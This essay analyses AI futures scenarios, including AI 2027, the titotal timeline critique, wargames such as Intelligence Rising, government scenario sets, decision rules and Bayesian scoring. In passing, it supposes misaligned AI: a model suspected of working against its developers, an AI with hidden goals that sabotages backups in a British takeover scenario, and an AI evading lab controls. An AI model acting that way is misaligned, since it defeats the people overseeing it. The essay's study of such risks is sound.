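Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the workshop and published it in August 2021. He told the writer Jasmine Sun that he had started writing scenarios in 2019. For this one, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange the plot to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. In his story, AI systems learn by 2025 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at the level of human experts. Developers use the same techniques to build the first AI assistants that are good at serious work, which arrive in 2026.

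Working at this level of detail made it "painfully obvious" to him how little he knew about the future. At many points he thought what he had written was implausible but moved on because he couldn't think of anything better. The detail also made his mistakes easy to correct. He had described the chatbots of 2022 as a novelty that people would pay for because they were fun, and the day after publication he learned that Chinese chatbots already had 10 million users and sales of $420 million a year. Grace pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from social media, since many people over 40 used television, radio or print.

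Kokotajlo expected events to depart from his story soon, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce their own story, written in 2021, that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair standard for comparing worldviews, because a vague forecast can look better than a specific one just by making fewer claims that could be wrong. When the AI Futures Project released AI 2027, he recalled that he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond, but it stops in 2026. Astral Codex Ten later judged it largely right, with some dates wrong.

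### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the same method for AI 2027. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again, according to the AI Futures Project.

In 2021 Kokotajlo had relied mainly on his own guesses. This time the team made separate forecasts of the most important quantities and published them with the story. One forecast covers when a superhuman coder will arrive, and another covers how quickly AI will improve after that. For each stage of that improvement, such as going from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to one that can do all of its research, the team first estimated how long people would take without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone would need four years, for example, and AI makes research ten times as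 fast, the stage takes about five months. A further supplement discusses what goals AI systems might develop.

In the story, such estimates explain why people act as they do. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company is six months behind the best American one. China's leaders therefore merge the country's AI efforts and plan to steal an American model. They expect to get only one chance, because the American company will notice the theft and improve its security, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one that they may not be able to steal. A reader who finds this implausible can identify the assumption they doubt, such as the share of computing power, the odds of a successful theft, or the idea that China's leaders would merge rival companies.

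More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The team also drew on its role-play sessions (tabletop exercises). Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the exercises and the research made them describe what AI systems, companies and states would do much more concretely than people usually do. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

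The team wrote the two endings differently. It wrote the race ending first, as the continuation it found most plausible. Then it returned to October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to stop using an AI that researchers suspect of working against them. From there the team wrote, over several drafts, the course of events it thought most likely to leave humans in control. It began with the outcome and looked for a path to it, a habit Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. MIRI's review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. A reader who sees two buttons at the bottom of a page might easily assume that the endings are equally likely, though the team didn't claim this.

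### The dispute over the dates

The team had published its model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, so outsiders could check it. In June 2025 a writer using the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned how the model extends METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can handle. In one version of the model, that length doubles at a steady rate, while in another each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland, who worked on the model, had given this accelerating growth a 45% chance, before allowing for AI's help with AI research.

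To see how much depends on this choice, suppose the first doubling takes five months and the goal is a task that takes a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

| | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| From 15-minute tasks to year-long tasks (13 doublings) | 65 months | 37 months |
| From 14-second tasks to year-long tasks (19 doublings) | 95 months | 43 months |
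| To tasks of unlimited length | never | 50 months |

The times in the right-hand column are 5 months, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and their total stays below 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, however many are added. An AI that started with tasks about 64 times shorter would reach the goal only six months later, compared with 30 months later under steady growth. With the accelerating curve, the date depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on what AI can do today.

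Titotal argued that the team's reasons for this curve were conceptually flawed, that its projections left out important variables, and that its more elaborate model was worse than its simpler one. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that, before reading the critique, its author had experimented with the team's simulation and set the probability of accelerating growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious.

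In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was "bad". Its main argument for acceleration is that an AI able to match people on tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which doubling at a steady rate never reaches. This is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point if such an AI is coming. It doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%, and the model's forecast dates depend on both.

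The team also defended publishing an imperfect model, because others could see where its estimates came from and improve on them. That defence is convincing, and the exchange with titotal supports it. Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to several changes. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for sharing code and giving the team a chance to respond. But the team also said it had wanted to justify the scenario's timeline in limited time. If the dates came partly before the model, the story and the model aren't two independent reasons to believe them.

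Titotal's critique matters less for the order of events. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2032, a theft, a race and a suspicious AI could still follow. But rival companies, chip supplies and laws would have five more years to change, and a plot in which China is exactly two months behind at the crucial moment might no longer be plausible. The team later revised one such detail in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives the leading American company two rivals only a month behind because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

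### What one group of writers can miss

The scenario that needed verification technology appeared in 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in chip factories and data centres would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites it can inspect, and China would have similar assurance about American chips.

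One reader admired the story's detail but noticed that the American government never takes over the AI companies, even though by 2028 the public is alarmed about AI and presidential candidates are proposing increasingly dramatic measures. The reader thought that the government would have both the legal means and a strong political motive to do so, and that the authors were tacitly assuming politicians would come to think about AI much as AI safety researchers do. Whether or not a takeover is likely, a story about governments and AI companies should explain why it doesn't happen. The authors had worked on the project for most of a year, so more time might not have helped, but they might have learned more from a role-play exercise in which someone played an ambitious senator.

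### Handing out the roles

Someone writing a scenario alone has to decide what the president, the Chinese leadership and the AI each do, while also keeping the plot moving. In a role-play, each of these has its own player, who pursues that role's goals. The AI Futures Project values its exercises partly because players following their roles' incentives should produce a story that is roughly in equilibrium.

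*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes how the AI Futures Project's exercise works. The exercise begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. Participants play the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a session lasts three to four hours. A facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides what happens when players' actions conflict, rolling dice if the outcome is uncertain. Players are supposed to produce the most plausible future they can, rather than try to win.

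In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing an AI that became more capable each round. He isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. This limits what any such game can reveal about the later stages. Human players who contain the AI have shown only that they can contain a person pretending to be a superintelligence. It is stronger evidence if the AI player wins, since a real superintelligence could presumably have used the same plan, but only if the facilitator was right to let the plan work.

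A lot depends on the facilitator. One player who took part in the AI Futures Project's game and in another was frustrated that in both, the response to a creative strategy depended on quick judgements by a busy game master. The player thought they had learned about the same amount from each, though the AI Futures Project session lasted more than six hours and the other an hour and a half.

### Intelligence Rising

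The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules in 2019. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI. It has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

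Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. In each round, a team chooses which AI capabilities to research from a chart showing which simpler capabilities the advanced ones require. It also chooses other actions, which can be open or secret. A government might fund a company, regulate it, spy on a rival or propose a treaty. The teams negotiate, the facilitators use dice to help determine the results, and the next round builds on those results. A team that puts all its resources into speed may be the first to develop radically transformative AI, but with a system that nobody can control.

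The organisers have reported on 43 games held over four years. They found that AI could badly destabilise the world even before anyone built radically transformative AI. Good endings almost always required cooperation between actors with strong incentives to compete, whether companies or countries. Players had very unequal power to steer events, partly because the most advanced models need so much computing power. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, and unexpected crises could change the course of play. The best chances of a good ending came from recognising the scale of the problem early, building trust over years, and then agreeing on treaties with rigorous verification.

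The AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion about verification while writing its scenario. This is mildly encouraging, though the two groups share many ideas about AI, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. The organisers base their findings on their own experience of running the games, and may remember the dramatic sessions best. The game is also meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, as well as to explore possible futures. If the rules make a hasty launch dangerous for everyone, players will tend to learn that they should cooperate on safety. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could write rules under which the fastest team usually wins and nothing terrible happens.

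### Crisis exercises and other games

Some role-play games focus less on how AI develops over several years than on how officials would cope with an emergency. RAND has run crisis exercises in which participants act as senior American national security officials. In "Robot Insurgency", which RAND described in 2025, they respond to serious cyberattacks without knowing at first who is behind them, and the culprit may be an AI that nobody controls. The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed, understandably, because threats and sanctions are designed to influence governments and officials have little idea how to deter a program. An exercise like this can reveal that a government has no plan for a particular situation, and officials can act on that without knowing how likely the situation is.

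The Institute for Security and Technology ran another crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington in April 2025. According to its report *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), staff briefed participants on the institute's research before putting them into the crises. Briefings save time, but they also give everyone the organisers' view of the problem before play begins.

Animal advocates have used the format too. *AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 in which 19 leaders of the animal movement tested whether their current methods would work as AGI arrived. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass protest, a standard tactic, struggled because governments cracked down on it and worried more about unrest as war became more likely. Advocates could use this result to prepare a plan that doesn't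 depend on street protest. But it doesn't show that protest will fail, because the organisers had partly designed the world in which the crackdowns happened.

### What a game can show

Avin (2024), one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, considers participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising way to explore the future of AI, provided that they are realistic, combine many kinds of knowledge and draw on data. These methods are good at finding overlooked moves. If a player representing China secretly breaks a treaty, the other players learn from a single game that someone in that position can find a motive and a method. Players may also discover incentives that nobody had written down. For example, a company's safety team might keep quiet about a problem because it expects the government to respond by seizing the company.

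Players can't learn how likely any of this is by counting games. Suppose a facilitator lets a cyberattack succeed on a roll of four or more on a six-sided die. Under that rule, about half of such attacks will succeed, whether the organisers hold 43 games or 4,300. Players' free choices are a little more informative, but the players know that no one will die, have half an hour to decide, and may know much less about Chinese politics than the people they represent. The history of treaties is a better starting point for estimating how often real leaders would break one.

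Players also help make the story in a game, and they may remember it more vividly than anything they have read. That vividness is useful for teaching, but it makes probabilities harder to judge.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Each detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because one more thing has to be true. But readers often find a more detailed story more probable. In 1982 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet the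 second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. The invasion gave the break in relations a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

A dated story about AI is made up entirely of causes like this. For example, a story might have three steps: a company automates most of its AI research by 2029, China then steals the resulting model, and the American government responds by taking control of the company. A reader who finds each step plausible will probably think the whole story is likely. But if each step has a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones have happened, the story's probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. If the chance of each step stays at 0.7 even when an earlier one fails, exactly one of the three will fail 44% of the time, so the story is more likely to get one step wrong than to get them all right. A story with ten such steps has a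 probability of less than 3%, and AI 2027 has far more than ten.

This is a reason not to treat any one story as a forecast, but a bad reason to dismiss its ending. If the American government would take over its leading AI company in half of the futures where the three-step story fails, perhaps because of an accident or an election, the chance of a takeover is 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.66, or 67%. Similarly, many routes may lead to the danger in AI 2027, or hardly any. Readers can't tell which from the story alone, because the writers had to choose one path. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this drawback. Even if writers think the United States has a 38% chance of nationalising AGI, they must decide whether it happens in the story. Readers also can't see which details the rest of the story depends on. The team warns that writers may come to overestimate the chances of a future they have described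 so thoroughly, and it recommends policies that would also work in other futures.

Imagining several detailed futures instead of one can also distort people's judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reported experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Japan and Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. Afterwards the experts estimated the probabilities of outcomes that excluded each other. These should have added up to at most 100%, but the totals were well over that. Thinking about each scenario had made it more believable, and the experts had not lowered their estimates for the others to compensate. The effect was strongest in the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, and who were generally his better forecasters.

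Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives a country a 70% chance of staying united and a 30% chance of breaking up. After imagining both futures in detail, she gives them 65% and 60%. Dividing each by the total of 125% produces 52% and 48%, so her estimate of a break-up has risen from 30% to 48% without any new evidence.

Kokotajlo's first argument for writing vignettes was that the attempt can show the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Tetlock's results suggest that increases in plausibility deserve less trust than decreases. A writer who finishes the story and now thinks the outcome more likely may have found a mechanism they had overlooked, or may just have made the outcome easier to picture. But if the writer gets stuck because no government in the story has a reason to sign the treaty, they have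 found a specific problem that other people can examine and perhaps solve. One precaution is to write down probabilities for all the main outcomes beforehand, including "none of these", and to explain every later increase by naming the step in the story that justifies it and the outcome that has become less likely.

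## Contrasting scenarios used to test policies

A single detailed story can make one future seem more likely than it is. Policymakers can instead test a policy against several deliberately different scenarios. If the policy fails in two out of five, they can look for ways to repair it without knowing which future is coming. They can't tell from the scenarios alone how much the repair is worth, because that depends on how likely those two futures are.

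### How to build a set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office, which advises the British government, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They chose the five uncertainties they thought would matter most: AI's capabilities, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. For each, they described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

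They then tested each extreme against all the others and discarded combinations that didn't make sense. There are 40 pairs to check, and rejecting one pair removes eight combinations. For example, if the team had decided that rivalry between the great powers could not coexist with wide access to the best AI, it would have removed eight futures. That would probably have been a mistake, since China has become the leader in openly released models during its rivalry with the United States. The team ended up with 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office wrote these up as narratives. It gives no probabilities, so readers shouldn't assume that these five futures are the most likely.

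The office published this first set in 2025, as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, and replaced it in June 2026. It now treats the displacement of workers as a sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

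| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wide access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

To test a policy, officials ask what would help or hinder it in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change today. For example, a hypothetical plan might use income tax revenue to retrain office workers. In Slow Burn, AI displaces few people, so the plan is small and affordable. In Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, while income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises, so the plan runs short of money when people need it most. Taxing company profits instead would also fail in that scenario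 because most of the profits go overseas, so officials would need another solution, such as building up a reserve now.

The narratives leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. They also leave out some important futures. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with limited adoption, though the Government Office for Science accepts that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could cause this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this combination, so a plan can pass all five tests without being checked against their worldview. There is also no scenario in which AI takes off and remains secure.

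Some conclusions that seem to hold in every scenario follow from how the office defined its scales. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, but no scenario could have contradicted this, because the office defined even the lowest capability score as AI that is substantially better than today's.

### Eight worlds and other sets

The simplest sets of scenarios vary only one thing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that does not represent the organisation's official view, describes four paths for AI progress. According to the OECD, they range from stalled to accelerated. These paths are a useful baseline for questions such as how soon schools should change what they teach. An official deciding whether to rely on American AI companies would have to add other uncertainties, because two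 worlds with the same rate of progress can differ in who controls the technology.

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, use three uncertainties and keep every combination. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Biden. The article appeared in Foreign Affairs, and the website Kritik Bakis later reposted it. It poses three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it hit limits for a long time and remain uneven? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough? And is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to imitate American advances later? Two answers to each question give eight worlds. In four of them, superintelligence is possible:

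| Copying a breakthrough | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | racing | get there first, perhaps with a state-led programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Hard | not racing | keep the lead secure, and slow down if safety requires it |
| Easy | racing | prepare defences against AI that many countries and groups will soon have |
| Easy | not racing | use a brief lead to build defences, or hold back from the race |

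Someone who argues for a giant government project is therefore assuming that superintelligence will arrive, that copying it will be hard, and that China is racing. An official might give these assumptions probabilities of 30%, 60% and 50%. If they were independent, the chance that all three hold, and so justify the project, would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%.

The variables that define the eight worlds probably aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn the second world in the table into the first. American export controls can also make copying harder. Because the United States can change which world it is in, a planner in Washington who treats the worlds as fixed will misjudge the effects of American policy. Smaller countries have less influence over the course of AI, so they can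 more safely treat the worlds as fixed.

Sullivan and Feldman define success largely as the United States having an advantage over China and using it responsibly. They discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but their three questions don't include whether people can control a superintelligence, and if people can't, winning the race in the first world is no better than losing it.

In March 2025 about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa for a workshop run by Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the three variables used in the exercise: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier.

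The workshop's five scenarios form a tree. In one, AI stalls at about its current level. In another, it becomes very capable and stays mostly under its users' control, but leaves society vulnerable. The other three have superintelligence by 2030. In two of these, people can control it. Two or more rivals have it in the first and might fight a war over it, while a single owner has it in the second and might become a global tyrant. In the last scenario nobody can control it, and the tree doesn't split this case by the number of developers because that number no longer matters much. Asking each question only where its answer matters keeps the set small, as in the conditional trees that forecasters use.

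Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they chose scenarios to illuminate neglected risks. That is a good reason to include three with superintelligence, but a reader who counts scenarios might wrongly conclude that superintelligence by 2030 is more likely than not. The choice of scenarios also weakens the workshop's main finding, that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. The participants could work out what such systems would mean for national security, but the exercise assumed the systems exist, so it is not evidence that they are coming.

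"Slow" also means different things across the sets. In the Canadian stall, AI in 2030 is barely better than today's, whereas in the British Slow Burn it writes nearly all code. A company that would go bankrupt without steady improvements in AI might survive the British scenario but not the Canadian one.

### Twenty policies for Europe

The most detailed attempt to test policies is *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It uses five scenarios. In Plateau, progress meets diminishing returns and Europe narrows the gap. In Big AI, progress continues but a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

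CFG began with more than forty policies. Each evaluator judged how urgent a policy was, how easily politicians could agree to it, how hard it would be to carry out and how well it would do across the scenarios. They also stated their overall confidence in each policy and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators thought the policy had serious drawbacks in a particular scenario.

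It calls six of the twenty very urgent. Under these six, Europe would unify its capital markets, hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and set up zones where companies can build data centres quickly. Europe would also use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and fund research on AI safety and on making models harder to misuse.

The report gives a verdict on how each policy would do in each scenario. The table shows some of them, slightly condensed.

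| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts | valuable | important | essential | vital | essential |
| AI-powered cyber defence | valuable | essential | critical | important | critical |
| Research on preventing misuse | critical | less urgent | essential | helps cooperation | highly valuable |
| Technology to verify agreements | less urgent | moderate value | essential | essential | important |
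| Prepare taxes for job losses | less urgent | important | important | useful | critical |
| Make European industries indispensable to AI companies | useful | most valuable | important | helps negotiations | less relevant |

An official can use the verdicts to see what purpose each policy serves. Verification technology is mainly insurance against a race, and it gives Europe something to offer if the great powers decide to negotiate. Hiring experts is the safest of the six policies, because officials need to understand AI whether they are regulating a dominant company or checking a treaty.

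The scale is harder to use for choosing between policies. CFG doesn't say whether "critical" ranks above "essential". None of these verdicts is negative, even though CFG warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. The flags for controversial policies record some of the harm, but the verdicts mostly show how useful each policy would be.

The evaluators also applied the same beliefs about what works in every scenario. CFG rates more European computing power as critical in Takeoff because it would give Europe some independence. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might say that more computing power in Takeoff brings disaster closer. A policy that does well in all five scenarios is therefore robust only by the evaluators' own beliefs. CFG could test how much this matters by asking a member of MIRI, a supporter of open models and Narayanan to score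 the same forty policies in the same scenarios. If all three rated a policy highly, CFG would have much better grounds for calling it robust.

CFG says governments should not pick and choose among the twenty policies, because the policies depend on each other. For example, a shared European research centre for AI needs the computing zones, and Europe can't credibly threaten to withhold its chip-making technology while it depends on others for energy. This may be true, but it makes the portfolio more fragile. CFG rates unifying capital markets, reducing outside dependencies and reforming taxes as low in political tractability. If each independently had a 50% chance of success, Europe would have only a one-in-eight chance of achieving all three.

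### Ranking three global strategies

Another way to use a grid of futures is to write the preferred strategy in each cell. The comparison of cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium does this for how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Here transformative AI means AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. In cooperative development, laws and international agreements give trustworthy developers an edge, and they use their AI to protect everyone else. In strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over the leading companies' work and tries to win. Under a moratorium, governments jointly halt development above some level of capability. In simplified form, the ranking looks like this:

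| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | cooperative development | cooperative development | cooperative development |
| 5 to 20 years | cooperative development | unclear | moratorium |
| Under 5 years | strategic advantage | strategic advantage or moratorium | moratorium |

If time is extremely short, a moratorium may be necessary even when alignment is easy, because criminals could misuse AI or countries could go to war before anyone has prepared. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might therefore favor cooperation, then racing, then a moratorium as their timelines shorten. Racing and a moratorium are almost opposites, and the choice between them could depend on a difference of a year or two that nobody can forecast reliably.

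The ranking assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference. It shows how the two uncertainties should shift a person's preference, so someone who thinks strategic advantage would start a war could accept every cell of the table and still reject that strategy in every scenario.

The strategies also differ in how easily a government can abandon them. It can turn cooperative development into a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules. Going from strategic advantage back to cooperation would be harder, because a race destroys trust. Governments could end a moratorium, but if chips had continued to improve in the meantime, AI might then advance very suddenly. People therefore have a reason to start with cooperation if they are unsure which cell they are in. They can switch later if they notice in time that they were wrong.

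### Three decision rules

To choose a policy using a table of scenarios, a planner also needs a score for each policy in each future and a rule for combining the scores. The scores here are invented, run from 0 to 10, and cover only two futures, one in which AI develops fast and is dangerous and one in which it develops gradually.

| Policy | Fast, dangerous world | Gradual world | Largest regret |
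|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing of AI developers | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Light rules | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Resilience measures | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Under the expected value rule, the planner weights each score by the probability of its world and picks the highest total. If the dangerous world has probability *p*, the totals are:

- licensing: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- light rules: 0*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*
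- resilience: 7*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − *p*

Resilience beats light rules when *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%, and beats licensing when *p* is below 2/3. Someone at 10% should therefore choose light rules, and someone at 80% should choose licensing. People at 25% and 60% should both choose resilience, even though they disagree strongly about the danger.

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a world and the best score available there. Licensing has no regret in the dangerous world but a regret of 10 − 2 = 8 in the gradual one. The largest regret is 10 for light rules and 3 for resilience, so the rule selects resilience. The rule appeals to people who think nobody can put a sensible number on *p*.

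However, adding an option can change which of the existing options the rule chooses. Suppose someone adds a moratorium that scores 18 in the dangerous world, because more turns out to be possible than anyone had thought, and 0 in the gradual one. The largest regret is now 11 for resilience, 10 for the moratorium and 8 for licensing, so the rule switches from resilience to licensing. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result. Expected value doesn't have this problem, since adding an option leaves the other totals unchanged.

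Both rules pick one policy, but a planner can also combine policies into a portfolio, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. A compromise between two policies is not enough. If half-strength licensing with half-light rules scored halfway between the two, it would get 5 and 6, which is worse than resilience in both worlds. Some mixtures are also impossible for governments, which can't both require a licence and not require one, whereas a funder can give money to people on both sides.

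A better portfolio might combine resilience now with a licensing law that takes effect only if certain warning signs appear. Suppose that preparing the law lowers the score by half a point in both worlds, and that using it in time raises the score in the dangerous world from 7 to 9. The portfolio then scores 8.5 in the dangerous world and 7.5 in the other, and its expected score is higher than that of resilience alone when *p*, the probability of the dangerous world, is above 25%. If the warning comes too late half the time, the portfolio's average score in the dangerous world falls to 7.5, and it is better only when *p* is above 50%. The value of preparing the law therefore depends on how likely people think it is that AI is dangerous and that the warning will come in time.

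### Is resilience enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience resembles minimax regret more than expected-value maximization, since they don't trust anyone's probabilities of catastrophe. They point out that a defence against one kind of danger can make another worse. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few companies, it may be easier to prevent a rogue superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, they will have concentrated power and made society depend on a few systems that can fail together. Measures such as early warning systems avoid this trade-off.

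CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* supports part of this, favouring defences that can adapt as threats change over relying only on controlling access to AI. In its report on policies, CFG adds that resilience is the most practical defence for countries outside the United States and China, because they have little power over the companies and computers that produce the threats. The US government can also stop a dangerous system at its source, so the case for choosing resilience over other defences is weaker there.

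Critics can object that a measure acceptable to everyone may be too weak if one worldview is right. In the British Take-Off scenario, an AI with hidden goals controls critical systems. The incidents that could have warned people look isolated, and the fixes appear to work. A reporting system might only reassure officials, and better backups would not help for long against an AI that can sabotage them. The only response Cass-Beggs and da Mota list for an uncontrolled superintelligence is international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it.

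The critics dispute the invented table's score of 7 for resilience in the dangerous world. Suppose the score is only 1. Then resilience beats light rules only if *p* is above 2/3 and beats licensing only if *p* is below 2/5, so it is not the best choice at any probability. Its largest regret also rises to 9, so minimax regret picks licensing. Resilience must score more than 2.5 in the dangerous world to have the highest expected value at some probability, and more than 2 to win on minimax regret. People can therefore often agree on resilience if they disagree only about how likely the dangerous world is, but probably not if they disagree about whether resilience would work there.

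Both sides have this weakness. Someone confident that AI is a normal technology could say strict licensing deserves a negative score in the gradual world, because it would entrench a few companies for decades. Strict licensing might fail in the dangerous world too, if a licensed company builds the rogue AI.

Supporters of resilience can reply that it makes stronger measures possible later. A government with its own experts is better able to write a good licensing law, and one that has invested in verification can check whether other countries are keeping to a moratorium. This is a good answer if serious but survivable accidents come first, as the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises seem to have expected, but a poor one if Soares is right that the world is unlikely to get such a warning and survive it. In that case a government would have to act before the accident, on evidence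 such as a laboratory test in which an AI evades its controls, and decide in advance which results would justify acting.

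## Scoring worldviews against events

To decide in advance which results would justify acting, a government has to know what each worldview predicts. An event is evidence for one worldview over another only if its probability differs between them. If an event is 60% likely under one worldview and 30% likely under the other, the odds in favour of the first double when it happens. If it is 90% likely under both, its occurrence doesn't help show which is right, however much attention it gets.

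Each outcome multiplies the odds between two worldviews by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one worldview gave to that outcome divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose one worldview gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten independent events, its rival gives 0.5, and someone starts with odds of 1 to 100 on the first worldview. Each event that happens multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

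| Events that happen | Odds multiplied by | New odds on the first worldview |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 6.2 | 1 to 16 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.8 | 1 to 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 1.2 | 1 to 82 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.8 | 1 to 123 |

Even if all ten events happened, the probability of the first worldview would rise to only about 6%. If that worldview is right, there is a 0.6% chance that all ten happen. Usually about six will, which barely changes the odds. It would typically take about 230 such events to raise the odds from 1:100 to even.

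Correlated events shift the odds less because the evidence they provide overlaps. If the ten events are rising scores on ten benchmarks, one better training method might cause them all. In the extreme case where they all happen or all fail together, they count as a single event, and odds that start at 1 to 100 rise only to 1 to 83. In milder cases, each worldview's probability for an event must be conditional on the earlier ones, as with Carlsmith's premises. After nine scores have risen, both worldviews might give the tenth a 95% chance of rising, so the tenth result would not shift the odds.

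### The olympiad prediction

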